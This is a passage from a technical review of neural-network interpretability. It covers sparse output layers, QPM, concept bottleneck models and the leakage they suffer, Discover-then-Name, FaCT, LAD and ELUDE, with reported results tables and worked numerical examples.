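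This loss in performance may depend on the design. *iBERT* (2025) represents each text as a mixture of learned "sense vectors" and reports matching or beating conventional embeddings on tests of style and meaning. But because the sense vectors are learned, someone still has to work out what they mean.

Nearly 14,000 questions are also too many to read, so Oda and colleagues replace specific questions with broader ones when explaining why two texts are similar. At many pairs of levels of generality, a "yes" to the specific question implied a "yes" to the broader one in just over two-thirds of cases, according to a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another.

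A dimension with a clear name can still have the wrong value. In one of the paper's examples, the system answered "yes" to whether the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework. Most people would probably answer "no".

### Does predicting human features show what an embedding encodes?

In many studies, researchers interpret an embedding without naming its dimensions. They train a model to predict, from the embedding, features that people assign to words, such as "is a bird", and treat accurate predictions as evidence that the embedding contains this knowledge. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this inference by replacing the features with meaningless ones.

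They used the input embeddings of BERT, which are the same for a word in every context, and three collections of human data. The McRae and Buchanan collections list features for 541 and 4,436 concepts, and most concepts lack most features. The Binder collection rates 534 concepts on 62 scales, such as brightness. For each collection, the researchers trained a linear model on 90% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, rotating which concepts they held out. They scored the top ten predicted features with F1 for the first two collections, and used rank correlation for Binder. They then repeated the procedure with other targets:

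| What the model had to predict | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real features, using the features themselves as input | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The shuffled targets gave each concept as many features as before, but chosen at random. The word-length targets replaced each rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the feature's name, such as 3 for "sun" and "bright". On the Binder data, these meaningless numbers were almost as predictable as the real ratings. (The paper also gives the figure as 0.73.)

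The researchers suspect that this happened because many features tied for the same rank. The target also depends only on a word's length, so every five-letter word has the same 62 values. A model could score well by learning a pattern that most words share. The study did not include a control that made the same prediction for every word, which would have shown how much of the score came from such a pattern.

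Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, write in *LLMs Explain't* that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores" as real ones. The table doesn't support this, since the real features scored at least twice as high in every collection. BERT's embeddings therefore contain information related to the real features.

A high score still doesn't show that the embedding encodes any particular feature. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories in the McRae data, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A small drop makes sense, because a concept has about 13 features on average and the others stayed the same. But an embedding could therefore fail completely on categories with little effect on its overall score.

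Scores for different collections are also hard to compare, because both the embedding and the method limit them. The score for McRae is 0.25, close to the 0.27 that the method achieves when given the features themselves.

Real features differed more clearly from meaningless ones on another measure, the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in the human data that were also its neighbours in the predictions. For Binder, this share was 56% with real ratings, 30% with word lengths and 19% with shuffled ratings. The researchers conclude that the method recovers which concepts are similar, but not which features make them similar.

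These controls don't directly test names for single dimensions, such as those from ICA or SPoSE, but they do weaken one kind of evidence for such names. Mahner and colleagues' word-association dimensions predicted human ratings on nine scales, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how positive a word is. But a linear model can undo any rotation of its input, so the same information would be available to it even if every dimension were a meaningless mixture. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, for example, SPoSE's 49 dimensions predicted human-listed features with a median AUC of 0.897, and a 300-dimensional embedding learned from text, without sparse or non-negative dimensions, scored the same.

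## What do output-layer weights explain?

A linear model fitted to an embedding shows what someone could predict from the embedding. A classifier's output layer is also a linear model, but it is part of the network, so its contributions explain each logit exactly. But for most networks, the list of contributions is far too long to understand.

### Why a dense output layer is hard to read

Researchers who study output layers usually call the dimensions of the final representation *features*. ResNet-50's output layer is *dense*, meaning that each class has a weight for all 2,048 features. Most of these weights are small, but together the small weights can contribute more to a class's logit than the large ones. Suppose ten features contribute 0.3 each to a logit and the other 2,038 contribute 0.002 each on average. The ten add up to 3 and the rest to about 4.1, so a list of the ten largest contributions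 would leave out more than half of the logit.

Many features are also correlated, which makes individual weights misleading. Even the sign of a weight can depend on which other features the model includes, as with vaccination in Lipton's flu example.

### Fitting a sparse layer

To fit their sparse output layer, Wong and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged and used the *elastic net*, a standard method from statistics. They first rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the sizes of the weights are comparable. For a single numerical target y and N training examples, the method finds the weights β that minimise

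(1/2N) Σ (y − β_0 − β · h)² + λ [ ½(1 − α) Σ β_k² + α Σ |β_k| ]

The first term measures prediction error. Classifiers replace it with cross-entropy. The second term penalises large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its squared and absolute-value parts.

The absolute-value part of the penalty makes some weights exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and α is 1, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.40, 0.02 and 0.

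Fitting the layer at a series of λ values gives a *regularisation path*, from a layer with no features to a dense one. Existing software was too slow for this, so Wong and colleagues wrote a solver that computes the path for ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics card. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out training data was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and a stricter one would keep more features.

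On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. Test accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

### How much do the largest weights explain?

A simpler way to shorten the list is to keep the dense layer and report only its largest weights. Lenders similarly give applicants the main reasons for a credit decision. To find out how much such a summary omits, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the k largest weights for each class, then using only the remaining weights.

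| Task | k | Dense, all | Dense, top k | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top k | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places-10 (10 kinds of scene) | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| SST (positive or negative sentences) | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Severe toxicity (yes or no) | 5 | 71.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

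On the sentiment task, SST, the dense layer does little better than guessing when it uses only its five largest weights, and removing those five from the full layer barely reduces its accuracy. An explanation based on them would therefore describe features that the classifier hardly needs. In the sparse layer, the five largest weights account for all of the accuracy.

The results in the other rows are less clear. On Places-10, either the dense layer's ten largest weights per class or the remaining weights alone are sufficient to support its predictions. For severe toxicity, five weights are too few even in the sparse layer.

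Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the weights to predict a model's output. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they showed annotators five features that the output layer used, without naming the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, with its weight. The annotators saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the features. The correct answer was the one the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the class.

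| Correct photograph | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The annotators did well with the sparse layer even when the model's preferred photograph belonged to the wrong class, so they were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising an object.

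Both conditions used the same encoder and differed only in the output-layer weights. Even perfect names for all 2,048 features would have been the same for both models, so the annotators could not have learned from names alone which features mattered for a class.

The study used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because the synthetic images for such networks are easier to understand. Its sparse layer had about 39 features per class. The researchers picked the five features at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest weight. A dense layer probably has many more features above that threshold, so five of them would reveal less about its output. The result therefore shows that a short explanation works for a sparse layer, but someone who could study all of a dense layer's weights might still be able to predict its output.

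### Using the weights to find errors

Toxic-BERT is a language model that classifies comments as toxic or not. Earlier research had found that it treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and its developers built a successor, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse output layers to both models. For each feature a layer used, they made a word cloud of the words that most affected the feature's activation.

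In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, these words no longer stood out in those word clouds. They made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted *against* toxicity, so the debiasing appeared to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

To check this, the researchers took toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT classified correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The classification changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. In the three examples they give, the toxicity score started just above the cut-off of 0.5 and fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. The test would be more convincing if they had also added a neutral word to the same comments for comparison.

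This finding required both the word clouds, which showed what the features responded to, and the signs of the weights, which showed that the model was using those words as evidence against toxicity.

Weights can also help explain individual mistakes. For more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Wong and colleagues showed annotators some misclassified photographs alongside synthetic images for the top feature of the predicted class and the top feature of the true class. The annotators said the predicted class's feature was present in the photograph about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. They judged the predicted class's feature a better match than the true class's feature 60% of the time. Many of the errors therefore came from patterns that people could also see.

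### Does the sparse layer explain the original network?

The sparse layer is a new model that Wong and colleagues fitted to the correct labels, not to the original layer's outputs, so the two models can disagree on any particular photograph. Their similar accuracies, 74.0% and 72.2%, do not show how often they agree. Both could be right on only 46% of the photographs and disagree on all the others, although the real overlap is surely much larger.

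The objection does not apply if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because its weights describe the model that makes the predictions. The sparse model is about two percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. If people keep using the original network, the sparse layer provides hypotheses about it that still need testing.

Wong and colleagues did this for Debiased-BERT. With "christianity" added, the original model classified the same toxic comments as non-toxic 62.2% of the time. This suggests that it has the same bias, though it may have misclassified some of these comments even without the added word.

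Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, took a similar approach with a different kind of model. They replaced a network's classifier layers with a decision tree that uses a weighted sum of a few features at each branch. They then used the tree to choose which neurons to block in the original network. This gave them considerable control over the network's predictions, such as preventing it from ever predicting a certain class, which suggests that the tree reflects how the original network uses those neurons.

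### Correlated features

In the quill example, two output layers gave identical results on the training photographs, although only one gave glass any weight. The elastic net has a rule for choosing between such layers, but the rule does not reveal which features the original network used.

Suppose two features are identical and their weights must add up to 1. The absolute-value penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for two weights of 0.5. The squared penalty is half as large for the equal weights, so it favours sharing the weight. Wong and colleagues note that highly correlated features therefore enter the regularisation path together.

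This preference for sharing can be very weak. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 when they tested their solver's speed. With λ = 1, the penalty would then be 0.995 for the unequal weights and 0.9925 for the equal ones. If the features were similar but not identical, a slight advantage for one in the training data could exceed this difference, and that feature could get nearly all the weight. With a different sample of photographs, the other feature might get it instead.

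A zero weight is poor evidence that a feature is irrelevant, because a similar feature may have taken its place. The same problem affects Wong and colleagues' suggestion that features entering the path earlier are more useful to the original network. A useful feature could enter late because a similar one had already entered.

Refitting the layer on resampled training data would show how serious the problem is. If a feature kept its weight in nearly every sample, the explanation could safely include it. Yan and colleagues used this kind of resampling to test whether names are stable.

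### Five features per class

A sparse layer can still be hard to read if its weights have many different sizes and some classes use more features than others. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) simplified the layer in *QPM*. Their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model gives each class a weight of 1 for exactly five features and 0 for all others, with no constant, so a class's logit is the sum of its five activations.

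The model uses only 50 features. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes uses five of them, so a feature contributes to 100 classes on average. This sharing discourages features that detect a single class, which would explain little about why an image belongs to that class.

To choose the features, the method starts with a trained dense network and solves an optimisation problem. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 if it does not, and let w_cd be 1 if it assigns that feature to class c. The method maximises

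Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

where each sum runs over all the classes and features that appear in it. The constants have the following meanings:

- a_cd is the correlation between feature d's activation and whether a training image belongs to class c.
- r_de measures how similar features d and e are in their correlations with the classes. The method ignores low similarities.
- b_d favours features that respond to a small part of the image.

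The solution must keep 50 features, assign five to each class, and give no two classes the same five.

The second term penalizes near-duplicate features. Suppose the model can keep two features, and the candidates are two beak features worth 0.6 and 0.5 in the first term and a wing feature worth 0.3. Without the second term, the two beak features are the best choice, with a total of 1.1. If the second term subtracts 0.4 for their similarity, their total drops to 0.7, and the best choice becomes the stronger beak feature and the wing feature, with a total of 0.9.

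After solving the problem, Norrenbrock and colleagues fix the assignment and train the encoder further so that the features adapt to their classes. The table compares the result with a dense ResNet-50 and with a layer from Wong and colleagues' solver, limited to an average of five features per class. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars covers 196 car models.

| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
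|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, five features per class | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| QPM, five features per class | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Five features per class are too few for ImageNet when the encoder is unchanged. QPM recovers nearly all the lost accuracy by changing the features as well as the weights. Its explanations are exact for QPM, but they reveal even less about the original ResNet-50 than Wong and colleagues' sparse layer does.

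On CUB, penalising similar features reduced the average similarity between a feature and its closest match from 0.34 to 0.23 and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0%. The penalty reduces the problem of correlated features, but different assignments can still work about equally well. When Norrenbrock and colleagues searched for much longer, they found assignments that scored 0.5% higher on the objective, but the resulting models were 0.1 percentage points less accurate.

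The simple weights make classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four of their five features. Those four add the same amount to both logits, so the choice between the breeds depends only on the remaining feature of each, and both of these respond to the head. The model should therefore confuse the breeds when the head is out of view, and it does misclassify a Doberman as a Rottweiler in that case.

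In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) applied the method to DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a small network, an adapter, to turn DINOv2's representation of each image patch into new features. The model averages each feature over the image's patches and again assigns five features to each class.

A model with five equally weighted features per class classified 88.3% of CUB images and 94.0% of Stanford Cars images correctly. A dense output layer trained on DINOv2's summary of the whole image reached 87.9% and 91.7%, so a model can use only five equally weighted features per class without losing accuracy. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a deeper adapter between DINOv2 and the output layer greatly improved accuracy. The five features are dimensions of the adapter's output, so their weights do not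 explain the dimensions of DINOv2.

### What do the weighted features detect?

Even the simplest weights do not show what a feature responds to. In Wong and colleagues' study, annotators could use the weights only because they also saw a picture for each feature. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by training features to match concepts named in advance, whereas QPM chooses features without concept labels.

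Some of QPM's features respond to several patterns. One QPM uses a feature that detects red eyes to tell bronzed cowbirds from shiny cowbirds. Among images of these two species, the feature's activation is higher by almost four times its average value when the eye is red. Across all 200 species, it is much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responds to other patterns. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that such features may have one meaning among similar classes and several meanings overall, but they call this example anecdotal. If they are right, "red eye" would explain the choice between the two cowbirds well, even though it would be a poor name for the feature in general.

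In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many concepts each feature contains. For each feature, they took the correctly classified training images from its assigned classes and recorded how much of each earlier channel was active. They reduced each image's record to a single number, chosen to separate the classes well, and clustered the images by that number. They chose how many clusters to use with a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. Each cluster counts as one concept, and the method assigns classes to these concepts instead of to the whole feature.

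The average was 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB, 2.4 on Stanford Cars and 4.9 on ImageNet. These numbers depend on the method, since grouping the images by their representations in another image network gave about 4.2 concepts per feature on CUB and over 5 on Stanford Cars, with similar benefits for the model's predictions. So it is clearer that the features combine several concepts than how many they combine.

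To test the clusters against a known answer, the researchers trained QPMs on birds and cars together. The QPMs used some features for both bird and car classes, although birds and cars have little in common apart from colour. MonoQPM separated the bird classes from the car classes perfectly in all three convolutional networks tested. But this is an easy test because birds and cars are so different, and it does not show that clusters within the bird classes match concepts people would recognise.

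Splitting the features also made the models' uncertainty more informative. A classifier can output a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency, and smaller sets are more useful. If one feature responds to both gulls and car bumpers, a photograph of a gull also raises the logits of some cars, which can add those cars to the set. On ImageNet, when the sets were guaranteed to contain the right class 88% of the time, MonoQPM's were 66% as large as QPM's. On a Swin transformer, which does not use ReLU, one measure of the sets improved and another became slightly worse.

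MonoQPM's concept detection depends on its class prediction. When a feature is active, the model selects one of the feature's concepts according to which of the feature's classes has the highest logit. Norrenbrock and colleagues designed it this way to keep the top prediction the same. If QPM misclassifies a car as a gull, MonoQPM will therefore treat a feature shared by the two classes as evidence of a gull. Splitting a feature into concepts narrows down what it could mean for a class, but it is not separate evidence that the concept was in the photograph.

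## Can an output layer be built on named dimensions?

A designer can choose the named concepts first, train one dimension to track each concept, and restrict the output layer to those dimensions, instead of working out afterwards what each weighted feature detects. If this succeeds, a short list of named contributions explains each prediction.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers tried this for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than their models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one dimension per concept and added a loss that pushes each dimension to match people's labels for its concept. Later layers receive only these concept values.

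Let g be the part of the network that predicts the concepts c from an input x, and f the part that predicts the answer y from the concepts. *Joint* training minimises

task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ concept loss(g_k(x), c_k)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions. *Independent* training fits f to the true concept labels, although f has to work with predicted concepts later.

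Koh and colleagues tested the models on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray grading (root mean square error) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
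| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

With joint training, the concept layer did not increase the error on x-rays, but raised it by 2.4 percentage points on birds. For the standard network, the last column gives the error of linear models fitted afterwards to predict the concepts from its activations. The concepts were therefore much easier to predict from a network trained on them than from the standard network.

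The concept layer can also make a model more robust. When the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background and then shuffled the backgrounds at test time, the standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the joint model got 48% wrong.

A user can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can replace the predicted value with the true one, and f recomputes the grade. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models' concept layer holds logits, so the researchers instead set a concept's logit to a typical high or low value from the training data.

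The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from people using the model. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues also gave every member of a species the same concept labels, so they describe the results as optimistic.

Only the bird models had a linear layer over the concepts, so only their predictions can be split into one contribution per named concept. The x-ray models used a small neural network instead. When the researchers replaced it with a linear layer, accuracy before any correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

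### When a named dimension carries something else

In one x-ray model, correcting the concepts slightly *increased* the error. Its λ was very low, so training put more weight on predicting the right grade than on predicting the right concepts. A dimension *leaks* if it carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, that its own concept's true value does not contain.

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wings", which both species have. The dimension's activation is 0.95 on every crow, 0.85 on every raven and close to 0 on birds without black wings. The name is right on average, and a cut-off of 0.5 identifies black wings perfectly. The logit for "raven" is 0, and the logit for "crow" is 20 times the activation, minus 18.

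| Photograph | Activation | Contribution to "crow" | Logit for "crow" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.95 | 19 | 1 | crow |
| raven | 0.85 | 17 | −1 | raven |
| raven, after correction | 1 | 20 | 2 | crow |

The model classifies every photograph correctly, and it explains its answer for the first by reporting that black wings contributed 19 to "crow". The arithmetic is correct, but black wings cannot be the reason for choosing "crow" over "raven", because ravens have them too. The answer depends on the difference of 0.1 between the activations, which the name "black wings" does not explain. If a user confirms that the raven's wings are black and sets the concept to 1, the model gives the wrong answer even though the user's input is true.

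### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. If crows and ravens share the same concepts and are equally common, that predictor is right half the time, so a model that always tells them apart has 50 percentage points of leakage. This measure misses leakage when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy, because no model can then beat that predictor.

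Other measures compare amounts of information. In the example, the true value of "black wings" gives no information about which of the two species a photograph shows, but the activation gives one bit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages this kind of difference over all concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.05, and a version that represents concepts probabilistically scored 0.11. An energy-based version scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the output.

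*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concepts so that their names no longer mean anything. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. A label-free concept bottleneck, which uses CLIP instead of human concept labels, leaked strongly because its output layer could extract the class from the exact activations. The latent class model showed no sign of leakage.

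### Removing leakage or living with it

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the output layer, as in the hard concept bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, the activation would be 1 for both species, so the model could no longer distinguish them. A less drastic option is to penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that two such penalties consistently lowered leakage scores across three image datasets and several designs.

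*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage is often the wrong goal. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list cannot be accurate. On the CUB bird dataset, an independent bottleneck with 22 concepts identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed dimensions reached 73.3%.

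To keep the hybrid model correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes mistakes the model makes when every concept has its true value. He compared the five largest output weights for each species in the two models. The models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra loss, they shared 2.0. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

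But the hybrid model's 500 unnamed dimensions could have small weights and still contribute more in total than the 22 named ones, as in Wong and colleagues' dense layers. The independent bottleneck, which lacks them, is 26 percentage points less accurate, so they must matter a lot.

Correcting every concept is also unrealistic when there are dozens. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained hybrid models on sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

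Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction changes a named dimension but leaves the unnamed ones unchanged, which can produce combinations that were absent from the output layer's training. They added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the task.

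### Finding the concepts first

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts in advance, and the encoder may be unable to detect some of them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found the features first and named them afterwards. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. The autoencoder rebuilds each image vector as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

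Since CLIP puts images and words in the same space, a feature's vector p can be compared directly with the vector T(v) of each word v:

name = the word v with the highest cos(p, T(v))

The vocabulary was CLIP-Dissect's default list of 20,000 common words. The researchers then trained a sparse linear layer on the named features for each classification task. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear layer trained directly on CLIP's image vectors, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

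| Dataset | Directly on CLIP | On named features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Places365 | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Using named features therefore lowered accuracy very little, even though all four tasks used the same features. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) also split image representations into named concepts. They report the best accuracy so far for this kind of model on 11 tasks, though it is still somewhat lower than that of ordinary networks.

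To test the names, Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most activated each feature. The participants rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The features scored better on both questions than CLIP's own dimensions, which were named with CLIP-Dissect. But features whose vectors were far from any word often showed no consistent concept. As in other studies of top images, the ratings could not show whether a name was too broad.

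The names also depended on the vocabulary. Two features named "bridge" became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" when the researchers added those terms to the list. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Someone reading that a photograph was classified because of "lisbon" would be misled, even though the feature and its contribution had not changed.

*Discover-then-Name* also tests whether the named features affect the output as expected. The researchers trained a model to separate land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the bird. Then they removed every feature unrelated to birds. Overall accuracy on test images rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for land birds on water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Removing the bird features reduced overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were good enough to divide the features into bird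 and non-bird groups, which is easier than getting each name right.

The autoencoder never uses class labels, so training for a task can't encode the answer in its features. Leakage is still possible because the features' activations are continuous, and the linear layer can use any information they carry beyond the named concepts.

### Exact contributions from any layer

Discover-then-name explains a linear layer on top of CLIP, but not the layers inside CLIP. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model whose logits can be split exactly into contributions from concepts, including concepts at earlier layers. The model is a *B-cos* network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. For a given image, these matrices multiply into one, so the layers together act like a single linear layer.

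The researchers placed a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passed on its reconstruction in place of the original activations, so the later layers depend only on the autoencoder's features. Each logit is the sum of those features' contributions, and each feature can be traced back to pixels in the same way. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks.

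These contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't give the effect of removing a feature, because the effective weights change with the input. In one common setting, a B-cos unit with weight vector w (of length 1) and input u outputs (w · u) × |cos(w, u)|. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, for a total of 5. If the first input is set to zero, w · u is 3.2 and the cosine drops to 0.8, so the output is 2.56. Removing the first input therefore lowers the output by 2.44, although its contribution was 1.8.

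Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting features, starting with the largest contributor. This reduced logits and accuracy faster than deleting features in the order given by other common measures of importance. At one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of features contributed to every decision. Those features are important to the model, but they would not explain much about why it predicted one class over another.

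In a user study, 38 volunteers rated how easily they could find a meaning in the ten images that most activated each feature. They gave FaCT's features much higher ratings than the B-cos network's own channels. Highlighting the pixels responsible for the activation raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point out of five. The researchers show this gain for features that were rated low without highlighting, and such features would tend to get higher ratings the second time anyway.

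The volunteers rated the features, not names for them. FaCT works without names, and the researchers added some afterwards with CLIP-Dissect. When the model classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, the features that contributed to both classes included two named "balls" and "jerseys", but also one that responds to limbs and was named "flexible". Even these names were the best of three suggestions for each feature.

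### Naming directions in an existing classifier

The models so far replace the original classifier, but Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), leaves it unchanged. A language model first proposes 25 concepts for each class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. To locate a concept in an image, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches the concept.

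These scores form a matrix S, with one row per location and one column per concept. The classifier's activations at the same locations form a matrix A. LAD keeps S fixed and looks for a matrix W with no negative entries such that

A ≈ SW^T

Each column of W is a direction in the classifier's representation, with a name from the start. If a location scores 0.3 for "tuning pegs" and 0.2 for "maple neck", LAD rebuilds its activations as 0.3 times the "tuning pegs" direction plus 0.2 times the "maple neck" direction, plus the other concepts' directions multiplied by their scores. For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the amount of each concept that best rebuilds the activations, without using CLIP.

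On 500 ImageNet classes, the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt activations agreed with its original ones essentially every time. A version that learned S freely, and so had no names, agreed just as often, so this agreement isn't evidence for the names. Akash and colleagues therefore measured how well adding the top concepts restores a prediction (insertion) and how much removing them degrades it (deletion). Higher scores are better on both. FACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that find directions without naming them.

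| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Retinal images, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 |
| LAD without fixed names | 0.942 | 0.507 | – |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 |

Fixing S clearly produces directions that matter more to the classifier. But swapping the names "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" wouldn't change the scores, so the scores don't show that either name fits. The evidence for the names is mainly example images, in which "maple neck" highlights the neck of each guitar. Running LAD with concepts from an unrelated class would help show whether the meanings matter or only the fixed scores.

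The percentages that LAD reports for an image measure how much each concept contributes to reconstructing the activations, not how much it contributes to the logit. A concept could account for much of the activations along a direction that does not affect the logit.

### What the names leave out

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, measured how much of a classifier's output a list of named attributes can reproduce. ELUDE first fits a sparse linear model that predicts the classifier's output from people's labels for each image. It then adds a few unnamed combinations of the network's own features to account for the rest:

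score = W_A · (labelled attributes) + W_f · (network features)

W_f has a low rank, so it can use only a few independent combinations. The order of the two steps matters because fitting both parts together could reproduce the network's output layer without using the attributes.

For a network that sorts scenes into indoor and outdoor, six attributes, such as sky and floor, reproduced 95.7% of the outputs. A linear layer using all the network's features reproduced 97.7%. With 16 kinds of scene, 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2%, compared with 78.0% for all the features. The attributes predicted homes and hotels almost perfectly but never identified seven of the other categories. Adding eight unnamed combinations of features raised the share of outputs reproduced to over 75%. Reaching that level without any attributes would have taken about 32 such combinations.

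Some of the unnamed combinations could be named after all. One responded most to castle-like buildings, which were not on the list of attributes. People could add such concepts to the list and repeat the process, which would shrink the unnamed part further.

Even the part that ELUDE assigns to attributes may not reflect how the network works. People supply the attribute values, so "bed" can predict the output "home" whether or not the network detects beds. ELUDE also fits the attributes first, so it assigns them the effects of anything that usually appears with them.

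Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird models. The true values of its 112 concepts reproduced only 29.4% of its outputs, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight unnamed combinations of the concept layer's activations raised the 29.4% to over 80%. For a typical species, ELUDE's explanation and the model's own output weights shared only about two of their ten most important concepts.

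Noisy labels may explain some of this gap, since a model trained on one set of labels per species would match photograph-level labels less well. But all 112 dimensions of the concept layer have names, so the eight unnamed combinations consist entirely of named dimensions. The model's output depends heavily on the exact activations of those dimensions, so a user who knew only which concepts were present could not predict it.

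## Does changing a named dimension change the output as its name predicts?

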